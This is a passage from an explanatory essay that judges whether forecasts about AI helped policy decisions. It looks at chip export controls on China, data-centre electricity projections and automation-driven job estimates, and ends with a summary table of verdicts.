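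The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. In the same week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The administration later loosened the controls on China too, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

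The forecast that Chinese companies would stay short of chips has held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The gap may narrow, since DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models.

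The forecast that chips would decide who leads has been less accurate. If the 14-fold difference between those two sites applied to training runs, and a model's ability depended only on training computation, Chinese models would trail American ones by about 21 months at recent growth rates. The best Chinese models are only some months behind. Chinese developers have become very efficient, and some may have trained their models on the outputs of American ones. DeepSeek trained the model beneath R1 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The 14-fold difference also comes from only two sites, and the leading models may have been trained elsewhere.

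Whether the controls were a close call depends on when AI becomes decisive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they benefit the United States by 60 units if this happens within five years, while Chinese firms are still short of chips. If it happens later, they harm the United States by 20 units, because American firms lose sales and Chinese chip makers grow in a protected market. The controls are then worth having if the chance of the early date is above 25%. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord divides it, puts the chance well above that threshold. Ord's own estimate of 20% is just below it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives only about 20% even by 2039. Under the close-call rule, even a rough forecast could help with this kind of decision, if officials knew which one to believe.

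The United States can lift its chip export controls in a day, but it can't undo how others responded to them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The government also can't take back the chips it lets through after lifting the controls. Without the forecasts, officials would probably have kept the older policy of blocking sales to military buyers and staying a generation or two ahead.

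It is too early to tell whether the controls on China have helped. They were meant to secure a lead in AI, and nobody knows how long the present lead would have been without them, or whether China's own chips will end it. Supporters can still reasonably argue that the large chip shortage, which a leading Chinese founder complained about, is already a benefit. The diffusion rule made almost no difference because its caps never took effect, though it might have done a little harm by showing middle-tier countries that Washington was willing to ration their supply.

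### Electricity for data centres

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 in 2025, so the projection implies growth of 16% a year. AI accounts for about three quarters of the projected increase. Utilities, grid operators and regulators use such forecasts to decide how many power stations and lines to build.

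The agency's earlier forecasts have been roughly right about the direction of change but have somewhat overestimated its pace. In January 2024 its central case was that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use a little over 800 terawatt-hours in 2026, with cryptocurrencies using about 160 and data centres the remaining 640 or so. If data centres' use grows by 16% in 2026, it will reach about 560, so the forecast will have been about 14% too high after two years, though the agency's definitions have changed slightly. The northwestern utilities' 1978 forecast was wrong by about as much.

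Local forecasts are much less reliable. The agency warns that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and that developers will not build them all. A developer may ask several utilities to supply the same data centre, so a planner who adds up the requests counts it several times.

An earlier forecast of this kind was badly wrong. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in the *Forbes* article "Dig more coal" that the Internet already used about 8% of American electricity and computers of all kinds about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within ten years. Mills had made the underlying estimate for a group funded by coal interests. Politicians and investment analysts repeated the figures.

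Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found within months that Mills had overstated the Internet's share of American electricity use about eightfold. Later work at the laboratory put the share for all office, telephone and network equipment at about 3%. Engineers also kept making the equipment more efficient. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres rose by 550%, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%, according to a 2020 study in *Science* by Eric Masanet and colleagues. In 2023, long after the forecast date, data centres used 4.4% of American electricity.

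The 2026 projection starts from a much better estimate of present use, and it allows for shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections. But efficiency could still surprise forecasters, as it did after 1999, and the agency cannot know whether AI companies will earn enough to keep building.

The consequences of an inaccurate forecast of power demand depend on who has promised to pay. In July 2025, Ohio regulators ordered new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Once developers had to make this commitment, apparent demand fell by more than half, from 30 gigawatts of requests to 13.

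Even such a contract may not cover the whole cost. Suppose a power station and its lines cost the same amount every year for 30 years, and a data centre guarantees 85% of that for the first 12. At an interest rate of 7%, the data centre's payments cover 54% of the present value of the cost. If it closes in year 13 and no other customer appears, households, other businesses or the utility's shareholders must pay the remaining 46%.

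Some electricity customers are already paying for forecast demand from data centres. In the grid region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, the market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough power for 2025–26 to data centres, including forecast ones. The money spent on forecast centres will have helped to prevent a shortage if they are built, but otherwise customers will have paid to guard against a shortage that was never coming.

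Planners who ignored the forecasts would still have had to assume some level of demand. American electricity use was almost flat from about 2007 to 2021, and a planner who expected that to continue would have built far too little. Waiting also risks a shortage, because a developer can build a data centre in two or three years and a utility may need twice as long to build a major transmission line. How much to build is a hard decision, but whether to demand guarantees is a much easier one, because guarantees cost little if the forecast is right and save a great deal if it is wrong.

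The effect of acting on these forecasts can't be judged before the late 2020s. A critic could say they have already done harm, since households are paying more for data centres that may never open. That is a fair criticism of places that let developers request power without guaranteeing payment, but a weaker criticism of the forecasts, because some extra demand has clearly arrived and a forecast of flat demand would have missed it.

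### Jobs and training

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a program on those labels, using nine features of each job such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%.

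The figure described what technology might be able to do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, but many people who repeated the figure took it as a forecast of job losses. The figure also depended on treating each occupation as a single unit. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers do, and put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%.

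Politicians quoted the forecast far more than they acted on it. In December 2016, a month before leaving office, the Obama White House cited both figures in a report on AI and the economy that recommended more training and stronger unemployment insurance. The British government announced a National Retraining Scheme in 2017, partly because of automation, and folded it into a wider skills fund in 2020. The US Congress let its main programme for workers displaced by imports lapse in 2022.

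The job losses did not come in the first decade. American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls at the end of 2024 than in 2013, and unemployment fell to 3.4% in early 2023. Forecasts of this type did contain some information about which occupations would grow more slowly. Using a later measure than Frey and Osborne's, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD found in 2021 that, across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6% in the occupations at highest risk and by 18% in those at lowest risk. An official could have used the ranking to decide which workers to help first, even though the headline number was misleading.

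The ranking looks worse when compared with what AI can do in 2026. Frey and Osborne gave developers of software applications about a 4% chance of automation and drivers of heavy trucks 79%. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A ministry that had used the list to retrain truck drivers as programmers would have steered them towards the work where AI has advanced fastest.

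Sarma and colleagues recommend building the programmes early and expanding them once job losses become visible, which does not require such a list. They warn, however, that this approach assumes disruption takes years. If AI automated much office work quickly, comparable new jobs might not appear soon enough for retraining to help. They also argue that voters will not keep supporting AI development unless governments make credible promises to manage the disruption.

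Officials would also need to agree on what counts as a visible effect. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab examined the mix of occupations across the whole economy and found no discernible disruption. Both findings could be right. If an occupation that employs 2% of workers loses a fifth of its jobs and none of those workers find new ones, national unemployment rises by only 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary slowdown. A good trigger would therefore track hiring by occupation and age.

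Systems that pay benefits quickly and run good courses are clearly worth building. People lose jobs in every recession, so these systems are useful whether or not AI is the cause. A government can also cut a course or a payment later, but it can't quickly rebuild an office it has closed. The 47% figure should not have changed the decision to build these systems, and it doesn't appear to have done so. Without it, governments would have made similar speeches about technology and spent similar sums on training.

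The main reason to doubt this verdict is that the forecast runs for up to two decades, to 2033. If AI displaces many workers before then, officials will look as though they ignored a useful warning. Officials who remember that the 47% never happened could also dismiss a better forecast now.

### The four verdicts

| Decision | Record of the forecast by late 2026 | Close call? | Reversible? | Likely policy without the forecast | Verdict |
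|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing-power thresholds | Weakening: training computation is a poorer guide to danger each year | No for the leading models, yes for those behind them | Yes in law, slowly in practice | Rules for every general-purpose model, or judgement after release | Helped a little |
| Chip export controls | Mixed: China is short of chips, but its models are only months behind | Yes, and it depends on an AI timeline | The rules are, but their effect on China's chip industry is not | Block military buyers and stay a generation or two ahead | Cannot yet be told (the diffusion rule made almost no difference) |
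| Electricity for data centres | Right direction, somewhat too high, unreliable locally | Yes on how much to build, no on demanding guarantees | Hardly, once a utility has built | Plan for flat demand | Cannot yet be told |
| Jobs and training | Wrong as a forecast of job losses so far, with some skill at ranking occupations before 2020 | No | Mostly | Much the same | Made almost no difference |
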